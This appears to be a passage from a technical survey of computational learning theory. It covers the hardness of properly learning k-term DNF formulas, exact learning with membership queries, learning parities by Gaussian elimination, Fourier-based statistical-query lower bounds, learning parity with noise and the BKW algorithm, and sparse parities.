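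### Rewriting the formula as a CNF

OR distributes over AND in the way that multiplication distributes over addition. A DNF formula is therefore equal to the AND of all the clauses that take one literal from each term. For example,

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ x₅ = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅).

Every k-term DNF can be written as a k-CNF, however long its terms are. The k-CNF has one clause for each way of choosing one literal from every term. If some term is true, every clause contains one of its literals, so every clause is true. If all the terms are false, each contains a false literal, and the clause made up of those literals is false. Pitt and Valiant, who credit this observation to R. Boppana, concluded that a learner for k-CNFs also learns k-term DNFs, in time n^O(k).

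This learner cannot be used to color graphs, because every graph has a CNF formula that fits its examples. The formula is the AND of the clauses xᵤ ∨ xᵥ for all edges between vertices u and v. A positive example contains only one 0, so it makes every clause true, while a negative example makes the clause for its own edge false. For the graph with four mutually joined vertices, the AND of six such clauses fits the ten examples, although no DNF formula with three terms does.

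Proper learning can therefore become easier when the class grows. The class of all 3-term DNFs and 3-CNFs is properly learnable, because the learner can always answer with a 3-CNF. Pitt and Valiant found a similar contrast for rules such as "at least 5 of these 12 features are present". Finding a rule of this form is hard if NP ≠ RP, but linear programming quickly finds a halfspace with unequal weights that predicts just as well.

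The larger class of hypotheses requires more data. There are at most 3^300 three-term DNFs over 100 variables, so for ε = δ = 0.05 the counting bound gives 6,652 examples for a learner with unlimited computing time. For 3-CNFs the same bound gives about 18 million. According to Servedio, after four decades n^O(k) is still the best known running time for learning k-term DNFs with constant k. But the number of examples needed for k-term DNFs, unlike k-CNFs, is only roughly proportional to kn, so an algorithm that is polynomial in both n and k remains conceivable.

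The learned formula can also be long and hard to read. Three terms with 20 literals each and no variables in common turn into 20³ = 8,000 clauses, and the learned formula may have many more, since elimination keeps every clause that is true on all the positive examples. Such a formula can predict accurately without showing the three separate conditions under which the target equals 1. An efficient way to find three terms that fit the same data would give a proper learner, so none exists unless NP = RP.

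### Allowing more terms than the target has

A less drastic relaxation is to let the learner output a DNF formula with a few extra terms. In the reduction, extra terms correspond to extra colors, so the question becomes whether it is easy to color a graph with somewhat more colors than necessary. Pitt and Valiant showed that for k ≥ 4, learning k-term DNFs remains hard even if the learner is allowed 2k − 3 terms.

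In *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (2007), Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues combined the reduction with a later theorem about coloring vertices under constraints that each involve three vertices. Satisfying all the constraints with any constant number of colors is NP-hard, even when two colors are enough. So if NP ≠ RP, no efficient learner for 2-term DNFs can output k-term DNFs, for any constant k.

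Lowering the required accuracy does not help either. According to Servedio, Khot and Saket showed that, for any constant k, no efficient learner for 2-term DNFs can reach accuracy 1/2 + 1/k with k-term DNFs as hypotheses, again if NP ≠ RP. For example, an efficient learner limited to 1,000-term DNFs cannot guarantee 50.1% accuracy. A 2021 extension covers hypotheses that are any function of k halfspaces, including neural networks with one hidden layer of k threshold units. By contrast, a learner that outputs 2-CNFs can efficiently reach any desired accuracy.

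When the number of terms is not constant, it is reasonable to let a learner for DNF formulas output a formula polynomially larger than the target. The simple reduction from graph coloring cannot rule out such a learner, because any graph with n vertices can be colored with n colors, so some DNF formula with n terms always fits its examples. Alekhnovich and colleagues therefore built examples from lists of r vertices, with a separate block of n variables for each position in the list. This magnifies the gap between graphs that need few colors and graphs that need many. They proved that if NP ≠ RP, no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas by outputting DNF formulas, even if the output may be larger than the target by any polynomial factor. The same holds for learners that output an OR of halfspaces.

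Servedio notes that Vitaly Feldman, one of the coauthors, later extended the result for DNF formulas to learners that can make membership queries. The graph reduction does not directly cover such learners because they may query inputs other than the vertex and edge examples. The graph alone determines the labels of those examples, but the labels of other inputs could depend on the unknown coloring.

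Both results assume only NP ≠ RP. Some sharper bounds on proper learners relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT.

### Learning with queries

Membership queries cannot make proper learning of DNF formulas efficient in general, but they help a great deal when the formula has few terms. Most work on this case uses the exact learning model, in which the learner can also make equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a hypothesis and either learns that it is correct on every input or receives a counterexample, an input on which it is wrong. A PAC learner can imitate an equivalence query by testing its hypothesis on a series of random examples, as it does with Winnow.

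Goldman and Mathais's *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle* gives a polynomial-time algorithm, for fixed k, that identifies a k-term DNF exactly and outputs it as a k-term DNF, even if some membership queries go unanswered. This is consistent with Pitt and Valiant's theorem, which concerns learners that see only random examples.

In 1992 Blum and Rudich found an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and 2^k, so it can handle about log n terms in polynomial time. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues explain its main idea in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025). Suppose the learner has an input y on which exactly one term T is true. It flips the variables of y one at a time and queries the formula's value after each flip, which stays 1 if the variable is not in T. Flipping a variable in T makes T false, so the value drops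 to 0 unless the flip makes another term true.

Such accidents can hide at most k − 1 of T's literals. Each of the other k − 1 terms has a literal that is false on y, and a single flip can make the term true only if it flips that literal. So at most k − 1 of the flips can make another term true. With n queries, the learner finds all but at most k − 1 of the literals in T, however long T is.

For example, let the target be (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₅) and let y be 11111, where only the first term is true. Flipping x₂, x₃ or x₄ gives 0, so the learner knows these variables belong to the term. Flipping x₅ gives 1, because the first term is still true. Flipping x₁ also gives 1, because it makes the second term true. The learner therefore gets x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄, which is the first term without x₁. Alman and colleagues call such a partial term a stem.

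The factor 2^k in the running time comes from finding a suitable y, an input that makes only one term true. Blum and Rudich's random search succeeds with probability about 2^−O(k), so the learner has to repeat it about 2^O(k) times.

Learning DNFs with O(log n) terms in polynomial time requires membership queries if the hypotheses must also be DNF formulas. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) proves that equivalence queries alone are not enough. An algorithm by Blum and Singh learns DNFs with log n terms from random examples in time n^O(log n), and its DNF hypotheses can be of similar size.

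### A faster algorithm after three decades

Several other algorithms matched Blum and Rudich's running time, but none improved on it until Alman and colleagues reduced it to

poly(n) · 2^Õ(√k).

This running time is polynomial in n for up to about (log n)² terms, ignoring smaller factors. With 1,000 variables, log₂ n is about 10, so the limit rises from roughly 10 terms to roughly 100, ignoring constants as well.

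The new algorithm finds stems faster because it doesn't need an input that makes only one term true. It starts from a positive example, goes through the variables in random order, and flips each one if the target's value stays 1. Provided it never flips a guard, no new terms become true, and terms that contain a flipped variable become false. Eventually the terms still true may share most of their literals. Flipping a shared literal makes them all false, so the n-query test finds it. The result is a stem that lacks at most 2k literals of some term.

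One such pass succeeds with probability about 2^−Õ(√k). Suppose m terms are still true. If they involve many variables, the next relevant flip is unlikely to hit a guard. If they involve few variables, some variable must occur in at least √m of the terms, and flipping it eliminates all of those at once. This variable comes up next with probability at least 1/(2k^1.5). O(√k) such lucky flips are enough, so the overall probability is about k^−O(√k).

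After finding the stems, the learner still has to find up to 2k missing literals per term. For this it uses Chebyshev polynomials, as the agnostic learners for conjunctions do. A polynomial of degree about √k can approximate a conjunction of 2k literals closely enough that the sum of k such polynomials, one per term, shows whether any term is true. The target is therefore a halfspace over new variables, each the product of a stem and about √k of the original variables.

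The algorithm learns this halfspace with Winnow2, a version of Littlestone's Winnow. Most of the candidate stems are wrong, so many of the new variables are irrelevant, but Winnow2's mistake bound grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. A small mistake bound matters because the algorithm searches for further stems in the positive examples from a failed run, so more mistakes in one round lead to more variables in the next. Alman and colleagues calculate that with the perceptron, whose mistake bound is polynomial in the number of variables, the list could grow to more than n^k entries.

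The learner has to use its queries to choose features that suit the target, because a list fixed in advance would be too long. Razborov and Sherstov proved that any fixed list of features that can express every k-term DNF as a halfspace must have 2^Ω(k) entries, at least for k up to n^(1/3).

The algorithm also has to limit which variables it combines with each stem, since allowing all n would give about n^√k products. It keeps a set of at most about k² log k variables for each stem. To add one, it moves step by step from a negative input to a positive one and looks for a variable whose flip changes the target's value, much as a learner with queries finds the relevant variables of a junta. That variable might come from a different, very long term, and there could be up to n such variables. So the algorithm compares averages of the target over inputs with a few randomly flipped bits. Random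 flips nearly always make a long term false, so variables that occur only in long terms hardly affect the average.

The algorithm is a theoretical advance and far from practical. In the published analysis, each of these averages requires on the order of k^200 samples, or about 10^60 for two terms. The algorithm's final hypothesis is also a weighted vote over products of variables rather than a short list of terms.

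## Parities with correct labels

A conjunction can be learned by testing each literal separately. Testing the variables of a parity separately can reveal nothing, but parities are still easy to learn because each labeled example gives a linear equation, and the learner can solve these equations together. This method works under every distribution. It needs access to individual examples, since statistical query (SQ) learners provably cannot learn parities efficiently.

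### Examples as equations

Describe the hidden set by n membership bits a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is 1 if xᵢ is in the set and 0 if it is not. The value of the parity on an input x is

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. In a labeled example the learner knows the x's and the total. Only the a's are unknown, and the equation is linear in them.

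Here are four examples over four variables:

| Example | Equation (mod 2) |
|---|---|
| 1100 → 1 | a₁ + a₂ = 1 |
| 0110 → 0 | a₂ + a₃ = 0 |
| 0011 → 1 | a₃ + a₄ = 1 |
| 1000 → 1 | a₁ = 1 |

The last equation gives a₁ = 1. The first then gives a₂ = 0, the second a₃ = 0 and the third a₄ = 1, so the target is the parity of x₁ and x₄.

Gaussian elimination solves such systems for any number of variables. The learner picks an equation that contains a₁ and adds it to every other equation that contains a₁, which removes a₁ from them because 1 + 1 = 0. The learner then does the same for a₂ with an equation not yet picked, and so on. If the equations leave some unknowns free, the learner can set them to 0. For 100 variables and the 1,447 examples that suffice by the counting bound, elimination takes fewer than 15 million single-bit operations. Kearns credits the method to two papers from 1992, one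 by Fischer and Simon and one by Helmbold and colleagues.

The learner can predict accurately even if the equations leave some unknowns free. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, the equations determine only a₁ + a₂, but the individual values of a₁ and a₂ affect the prediction only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. If such inputs were common, the sample would probably contain one. In general, the learner outputs a parity that agrees with the whole sample, so the counting bound applies for any distribution of examples.

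*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) describes the same method without equations. A learner can deduce the label of any input that is a sum (mod 2) of earlier examples, because the label must be the sum of their labels. For example, if 1100 has label 1 and 0110 has label 0, then their position-by-position sum, 1010, must have label 1 + 0 = 1. Each time the learner is given the label of an input that is not such a sum, the number of inputs whose labels it can deduce doubles. This can happen at most n times, because there are only 2^n inputs. A learner that predicts only when it can deduce the label therefore never makes a mistake, and it abstains at most n times on any sequence of examples.

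Under the uniform distribution, slightly more than n random examples are enough to find the target exactly. Any wrong parity disagrees with the target on half of all inputs, so it agrees with the target on m random examples with probability 2^(−m). For n = 100 there are fewer than 2^100 wrong parities, and after 110 examples the chance that any of them fits them all is below 1 in 1,000.

The method extends to some larger classes. Servedio notes that a learner can treat each product of at most k variables as a new variable, as with k-CNFs. It can then learn polynomials modulo 2 of degree at most k, such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅ for k = 2, in time n^O(k). A related algorithm learns functions that equal 1 exactly when several hidden parities all equal 0. If these parities are all 0 on two inputs, they are also 0 on the inputs' sum modulo 2, so the learner can output 1 on every sum of positive examples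 and 0 elsewhere.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose the third example above is mislabeled as 0011 → 0. Its equation becomes a₃ + a₄ = 0, so a₄ = 0, and the learner outputs x₁ alone. This hypothesis fits all four examples but disagrees with the true parity whenever x₄ is 1. Under the uniform distribution, one wrong membership bit therefore makes the hypothesis wrong on half of all inputs, which is no better than random guessing.

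These four equations have exactly one solution whatever the labels are, so each of the 16 possible lists of labels leads to a parity that fits perfectly. The learner therefore cannot detect a wrong label from the calculation.

More data can reveal that there is an error without showing where it is. Let the fifth example be 1111 → 0, which is correct. Since 1111 is the sum of 1100 and 0011, its label should be the sum of theirs, but those labels now add up to 1. The learner can remove the contradiction by changing any one of the three labels:

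| Label changed | Resulting parity |
|---|---|
| 0011 | x₁, x₄ (correct) |
| 1111 | x₁ |
| 1100 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ |

All three repairs fit the data equally well. With many more examples, the true parity would agree with more labels than any other parity, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently when a fixed share of the labels is randomly wrong. Averages over many examples solve this problem for conjunctions but are of little use for parities. Measuring how strongly functions are correlated helps show why.

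### Correlations and the Fourier expansion

From here on, +1 stands for 0 and −1 stands for 1, in both variables and labels. Addition modulo 2 then becomes multiplication, and the parity of the variables in a set S is their product, written χ_S(x). For the empty set, χ_S is the constant +1.

The correlation of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)g(x) over all 2^n inputs. For functions with values ±1, this is the fraction of inputs on which they agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. If the correlation is 0, knowing one function doesn't help in guessing the other.

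Any two different parities have correlation 0. Their product is the parity of the variables in exactly one of the two sets, since xᵢ · xᵢ = 1. Flipping one of those variables changes the sign of the product, so the inputs form pairs whose products cancel in the average.

There are 2^n parities, and the real-valued functions on 2^n inputs form a space of 2^n dimensions. Functions that are mutually uncorrelated are linearly independent, so the parities are a basis for this space. As *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) sets out, every function f can therefore be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities:

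f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with one term for each set S.

This is the Fourier expansion of f. The weight f̂(S), called a Fourier coefficient, is the correlation of f with χ_S, because multiplying both sides by χ_S and averaging removes all the other terms.

Multiplying the expansion by itself and averaging gives Parseval's identity:

average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)².

The product of two different parities averages to 0, so only the squares remain. If f takes only the values ±1, f(x)² is always 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1. A Boolean function therefore cannot be strongly correlated with many parities. For example, at most 100 parities can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it, because 100 × 0.1² = 1.

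Compare the AND of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with their parity:

| Correlation with | AND of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Parity of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| The constant +1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ or x₃ | 1/4 each | 0 |
| Parity of two of them | −1/4 each | 0 |
| Parity of all three | 1/4 | 1 |
| Another variable, such as x₄ | 0 | 0 |

In the original notation, the AND agrees with x₁ on the four inputs where x₁ is 0 and on 111, and disagrees on the other three, so the correlation is 5/8 − 3/8 = 1/4. The squared coefficients sum to 1, as they should, with 9/16 from the constant and 1/16 from each of the other seven.

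A learner can find the variables of this AND one at a time, because each has a correlation of 1/4 with the labels and irrelevant variables have none. With the parity, x₁ has correlation 0 with the labels, just as the irrelevant variable x₄ does. The parity of any two of the three variables also has correlation 0, and the same is true of incomplete sets of variables from longer parities. If the hidden parity has 50 variables, a guess that contains 49 of them predicts no better than a guess that contains none, so the learner cannot improve a guess step by step.

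The correlations for an AND also shrink as it gets longer. In an AND of k variables, each variable has a correlation of 2^(1−k) with the labels, or about 0.000002 for k = 20. But when k is large, a learner can output the constant function "always false" with almost no error. For a parity, any constant function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, however many variables the parity has.

These zeros depend on the uniform distribution. If each variable is instead independently true with probability 1/4, its average in ±1 notation is 1/2. The parity of x₁, x₂ and x₃ then has a correlation of 1/4 with x₁, because multiplying the two leaves x₂x₃, whose average is 1/2 × 1/2. Its correlation with x₄ is only 1/16, so the correlations now distinguish relevant variables from irrelevant ones. But for a parity of 20 variables, the correlation with each of them is about 0.000002, and a constant function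 also predicts poorly because the parity is still true on almost exactly half of the inputs. A distribution-free learner must also succeed under the uniform distribution, where the correlations are zero.

### The lower bound for statistical queries

Besides testing single variables, an SQ learner can query any 0–1 function φ(x, y) with tolerance τ, for example how often the label is true when most of the variables are true. Even so, learning parities under the uniform distribution takes about 2^n · τ² queries, and the proof uses little more than Parseval's identity.

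The proof begins by splitting the query into a part that ignores the label and a part that measures a correlation with it. Reyzin attributes this step to Bshouty and Feldman. Define

u(x) = (φ(x, +1) + φ(x, −1)) / 2 and v(x) = (φ(x, +1) − φ(x, −1)) / 2.

Then φ(x, y) = u(x) + y · v(x), as one can check by setting y to +1 and to −1. If the target is the parity χ_S, the label y is χ_S(x), and the true answer to the query is

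U + v̂(S),

where U is the average of u and v̂(S) is the correlation of v with χ_S. U is the same for every target. A learner that knows the inputs are uniform could calculate it without any data, so everything the query can reveal about the target is in v̂(S).

By Parseval's identity, the squares of the correlations v̂(S) sum to the average of v², which is at most 1/4 because v takes only the values 0 and ±1/2. So at most 1/(4τ²) target parities can have a correlation with v larger than τ in absolute value. Many papers allow queries with values from −1 to 1, which gives a limit of 1/τ². The rest of the argument uses this simpler, looser limit.

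Suppose that the reply to every query is U. Each such reply is valid for every parity whose correlation with v is within ±τ, so it excludes at most 1/τ² parities. The learner may base each query on earlier replies, but this doesn't help, because it could have calculated those replies itself. After q queries, at least 2^n − q/τ² parities are consistent with every reply, and the learner outputs the same hypothesis for all of them.

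If two parities remain, the hypothesis cannot be close to both, because they differ on half of all inputs. Its error is at least 1/4 for one of them. So a learner that guarantees an error below 1/4 must exclude all parities but one, which takes at least

(2^n − 1) · τ² queries.

For n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each reply excludes at most a million parities out of about 1.27 × 10^30, so the learner needs about 1.3 × 10^24 queries. At a billion queries a second, that would take 40 million years. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem with 110 examples.

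Accepting a less accurate hypothesis hardly helps. A hypothesis that is right on 51% of inputs has a correlation of 0.02 with the target, and by Parseval's identity it can correlate this strongly with at most 2,500 parities. Letting the learner make random choices does not help much either. If the target is a random parity, the chance that any of a billion queries with τ = 0.001 gets a reply other than U is less than 1 in 10^15.

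Kearns's original proof describes the same obstacle in terms of variance. When the target varies over all parities, the true answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2). For n = 100, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 4 × 10^(−16), which is far too small to detect with any realistic sample.

The limit on τ is essential. The query "x₁ is the only true variable and the label is true" has an average of 2^(−n) if x₁ is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. With a tolerance below half of 2^(−n), n such queries, one for each variable, would reveal the whole set. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, point out that queries with zero tolerance are as powerful as membership queries under the uniform distribution. But random examples cannot supply such precise answers in practice,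 because with 100 variables a learner would need about 10^30 examples to see that input once.

### SQ dimension

The argument for parities relies on the fact that there are so many of them and that they are mutually uncorrelated. Blum and colleagues turned this into a general measure of how hard a class is for SQ learners. In the version that Reyzin uses, the SQ dimension of a class under a distribution D is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose correlations with one another all lie between −1/d and 1/d. Correlations here are averages over D. A learner whose queries all have tolerance τ or more then needs at least

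(dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

The 2^n parities are pairwise uncorrelated under the uniform distribution, so their SQ dimension is 2^n. For n = 100 and τ = 0.001, the general formula gives about 6 × 10^23 queries, half the number from the direct argument.

A small SQ dimension d also lets a learner do slightly better than guessing with few queries. The learner takes a longest possible list of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class and queries the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must be on the order of 1/d, because otherwise the target could be added to make the list longer. The function with that correlation, or its negation, then has the small advantage the learner needs. So the SQ dimension determines, up to a polynomial, how many queries it takes to gain any advantage over guessing. However, the learner needs the list in advance, and finding one may itself be hard.

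Conjunctions and parities both have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of about n, but the SQ dimension separates them. An SQ learner can learn conjunctions by testing each literal with one query, so their SQ dimension is at most polynomial in n under every distribution. According to Reyzin, Sherstov proved that a class with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d has SQ dimension at most 2^O(d), so parities are about as hard for SQ learners as any class with the same data requirements can be.

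Like other SQ lower bounds, this one needs no unproven assumption, so it would hold even if P equaled NP.

### Combining examples

Kearns found that practically every class known to be efficiently PAC-learnable was also learnable from statistical queries, with parities a notable exception. Parities have since been the standard example of the difference between the two models. A statistical query evaluates φ on each example separately and averages the results, while Gaussian elimination adds examples together and tracks the exact label of each sum. The distinction also matters for neural networks because, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), their training gradients are estimates of averages over examples.

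Statistical queries about small groups of examples are still not enough to learn parities. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman considered queries about groups of t examples, such as "how often do two random examples have the same label and an even number of true variables in common?" They proved that if t is at most proportional to log n, any class that can be learned with such queries can also be learned slightly better than guessing with queries about single examples. Parities cannot be learned even that well with polynomially many single-example queries of reasonable tolerance. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, may have to add up as many as n examples to reach a single conclusion.

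This reliance on individual examples can make the output unstable even when every label is correct. An algorithm is replicable if two runs on fresh samples, with the same internal random choices, nearly always output exactly the same hypothesis. Gaussian elimination is replicable under the uniform distribution, where a large enough sample leaves only one solution, but it may not be under other distributions. Suppose an input u supplies information that no other input does, and appears on average once in m examples. A sample of m examples misses u with probability about 37%, so nearly half the time only one of two samples contains u, and the two runs may then output different parities.

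Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, gave the first efficient algorithm that learns parities replicably under every distribution. Simply varying the sample size cannot work, because they construct a single distribution that causes this kind of disagreement at every sample size short of an exponentially large one. Their algorithm instead discards information that rests on too few examples:

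1. Divide the sample into groups. Each group takes examples in order, skipping any that is a sum of examples already in the group, and the next group starts from the examples left over.
2. For each group, find the set of all inputs that are sums of its examples. Count how many groups produce each such set.
3. Discard the sets whose count is below a random threshold, which is the same in both runs, and keep the largest set that remains.
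4. Solve the equations for the examples in that set, and use the shared random choices to pick one of the solutions.

The counts differ little between two samples, so the threshold rarely falls between them and both runs usually keep the same set. That set covers nearly all of the examples, which keeps the error small. Before this result, every PAC learning task known to have an efficient replicable algorithm for all distributions was also learnable from statistical queries. Parities show that a learner can be stable from one sample to the next without relying only on averages. The algorithm tolerates the loss of a few examples, but it solves exact equations, so the labels must be correct.

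## Parities with wrong labels, sparse parities and juntas

No known algorithm finds a hidden parity in polynomial time when a fixed share of the labels is wrong at random. The search takes less time if the parity has only a few variables, though the running time still rises steeply with their number. Learning an arbitrary function of a few variables is similarly difficult, even when all the labels are correct.

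### Learning parity with noise

In the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), the inputs are uniformly random, and each label is the value of a hidden parity, flipped independently with a fixed probability η below one half. Each example gives an equation in the membership bits of the hidden set,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + e = y (mod 2),

where y is the label and e is an unknown error that equals 1 with probability η.

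The learner needs little data. For n = 100 and 10% noise, 400 examples are enough. The true parity agrees with about 360 of the labels, and a typical wrong one agrees with about 200. The chance that any of the 2^100 wrong parities agrees with 320 or more is below 1 in 2,000. But trying every parity to find the one that agrees with the most labels takes about 2^n steps.

Gaussian elimination fails because adding equations also adds their errors. The sum of two labels is correct if both are right or both are wrong, which at 10% noise has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. In general, as Blum and colleagues prove by induction, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

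1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

At 10% noise, each label added to a sum multiplies the sum's advantage over guessing by 0.8. A sum of 10 labels is right about 55% of the time, and a sum of 50 labels about 50.0007% of the time. For n = 100, Gaussian elimination typically adds about 50 labels to determine whether each variable is in the parity.

If the learner solves n independent equations, the solution is correct only if all n labels are. At 10% noise, this happens with probability 0.9^n. The learner can keep choosing different sets of n examples, solving each set and testing the result on the other labels. This takes about 38,000 attempts for n = 100, which is easy for a computer, but about 6 × 10^45 for n = 1,000. At any fixed noise rate, the number of attempts grows exponentially with n. If only about one label in n were wrong, a set of n examples would be free of errors about 37% of the time,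 and the problem would be easy.

The independence of the errors also matters. If the examples came in pairs, and each pair was known to contain at most one wrong label, the product of the two errors would be 0, so each pair would give an exact quadratic equation in the membership bits. The learner could then treat products of two bits as new unknowns and use Gaussian elimination. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) gives explicit time bounds for algebraic attacks on structured noise, and they are polynomial in n if the degree of the equations is fixed. In LPN, every pattern of errors is possible, so the learner has no such equation.

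### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

The algorithm of Blum and colleagues, usually called BKW, uses many more examples in order to add up fewer of them. It looks for a small group of examples whose inputs sum to 100…0. The parity of that input is a₁, so the sum of the group's labels is a noisy copy of a₁. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the n variables into r blocks of b variables each, and draw r · 2^b examples.
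2. Sort the examples into groups that agree on the last block. In each group, pick one example at random, add it to each of the others, and discard it. The last block of every sum is now all 0s.
3. Do the same for the next-to-last block, and continue until only the first block can contain 1s.
4. Look for the input 100…0 among the sums that remain. If it is there, record the sum of the labels that went into it.
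5. Repeat with fresh examples and take the majority of the recorded values as a₁. Find the other membership bits in the same way, after moving the variables to different positions.

For example, take six variables in three blocks of two. The inputs 11 01 10 and 01 11 10 agree on the last block, and their sum is 10 10 00. The inputs 10 00 11 and 10 10 11 also agree on the last block, and their sum is 00 10 00. These two sums agree on the middle block, and adding them gives 10 00 00. At 10% noise, the sum of the four labels equals a₁ with probability 70%.

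Each round discards at most one example per group, or 2^b in all, so at least 2^b sums remain after r − 1 rounds. These sums are uniformly random among the 2^b inputs that are 0 outside the first block, so at least one of them is 100…0 with probability about 63%. The algorithm chooses which examples to add without using their labels, so the errors remain random.

The number of original examples in each sum doubles in every round and reaches 2^(r−1). Using more blocks makes each block shorter, which reduces the number of examples per run, but every additional block squares the factor (1 − 2η)^(2^(r−1)) and so greatly increases the number of runs. Blum and colleagues use about ½ log₂ n blocks of 2n/log₂ n variables. Each sum then contains about √n/2 examples, and 2^O(√n) runs are enough. This is small compared with the 2^b examples in a run, so the total time is

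2^O(n/log n).

The number of examples is of the same order. For n = 1,000 and 25% noise, the three methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Try every parity | 2^1000 parities | about 10,000 |
| Solve sets of n examples until one has no errors | 2^415 sets | about 10,000 |
| BKW with five blocks of 200 variables | 2^240 examples to process | 2^240 |

Lyubashevsky later reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ > 0. His algorithm generates the many examples that BKW needs by adding small random groups of the original ones. These sums have noisier labels, and the running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n). In *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026), Kothari, Lin and Manohar still described these two results as the best known.

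A faster algorithm may be possible, because sums much shorter than the ones BKW finds usually exist. Blum and colleagues point out that an efficient way to find a sum within a constant factor of the shortest would reduce the running time to 2^O(√n).

### Noise tolerance without statistical queries

BKW also gave the first class known to be learnable from randomly mislabeled examples but not from statistical queries (SQ). The class consists of parities that involve only the first k variables, where k is a small constant times log n · log log n. BKW learns these parities in polynomial time at any fixed noise rate, since k/log k is about log n. No efficient SQ learner exists, because there are more than polynomially many of these parities and they are mutually uncorrelated.

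A lower bound for another restricted kind of algorithm also overstates the difficulty of noisy parities. Kothari and colleagues study refutation, in which the labels are coin flips and the algorithm must certify that no parity agrees with noticeably more than half of them. Failing to find such a parity does not prove that none exists. Their algorithm starts like BKW by grouping equations that agree on a block, but then adds all pairs within each group. If the groups are of equal size and some parity has correlation c with the original labels, it has correlation at least c² with the new ones. Once every block is 0, the equations contain no unknowns, and the algorithm only has to count the labels. If nearly half of them are 1, no parity had a large correlation with the original labels. To limit the number of equations, the algorithm splits large groups and pairs equations only within the parts.

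This takes 2^O(n/log n) time, like BKW. Kothari and colleagues also prove that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimization methods, needs degree proportional to n to refute a version in which each equation has about n/log n variables. The new algorithm is faster than the 2^Ω(n) time that researchers usually infer from such a bound. A convincing lower bound for LPN must therefore cover algorithms that add equations together.

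### Cryptography based on LPN

LPN is useful in cryptography because anyone who knows the hidden set can easily remove the parity from a label, while to others the labels look random. Two people who share the set can use it to send a secret bit. The sender picks a random input, computes its noisy parity, adds the bit modulo 2 and sends the result with the input. The recipient subtracts the parity to get the bit, which is wrong with probability η. An error-correcting code can reduce this probability.

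Kothari and colleagues list pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption, message authentication and zero-knowledge proofs among the constructions that rely on LPN. Sparse LPN, in which each equation involves only a few variables, can be used to build public-key encryption and is the starting point for one argument that DNF formulas are hard to learn. It differs from learning a sparse parity, which has a small hidden set but ordinary random inputs.

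Cryptographers also use learning with errors (LWE), in which the equations are modulo a larger number and the errors are small. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes slightly more than n LWE equations from random ones in time 2^Θ(n/log log n), for certain ranges of the modulus and the error size. This is not an attack on LPN, and Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to the encryption standard ML-KEM, which uses equations with extra structure.

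### Sparse parities

If the hidden set has k variables, the learner can try all sets of that size, roughly n^k for small k. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 such sets. With correct labels this search is unnecessary, since Gaussian elimination takes polynomial time for every k.

Gregory Valiant, in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, reduced the time with noisy labels to less than n^(0.8k). (The Valiant who defined PAC learning is Leslie Valiant.) One way to see how is to split the hidden set into two halves, A and B. The learner keeps only the examples with label 0 and computes the parity of every set of k/2 variables on each of them, which gives about N = n^(k/2) columns of bits. Most pairs of columns are unrelated, but the columns for A and B agree much more than half the time, because on these examples the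 two parities are equal unless the label is wrong.

Comparing all pairs of columns would take about N² = n^k steps, no better than brute force. Instead, the learner writes the bits as ±1, randomly divides the columns into bundles of about N^0.3, and adds up the columns in each bundle. The bundles containing A and B are still slightly correlated, and with enough examples this correlation stands out from the random variation. The learner uses fast matrix multiplication to compare all the bundles at once, then checks individual columns only in the two bundles that match best. This takes about N^1.62 steps, or n^(0.81k). A related method lowers the exponent to just under 0.8k. In the example with k = 10, N is about 8 × 10^12 and N^1.62 is about 10^21, ignoring constant factors.

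The noise rate affects this running time only through a factor polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). An earlier algorithm by Grigorescu and colleagues has an exponent of about (1 + 4η²)k/2, which is 0.52k at 10% noise but approaches k as η approaches one half. Valiant's algorithm has the smaller exponent only when η is above about 0.39.

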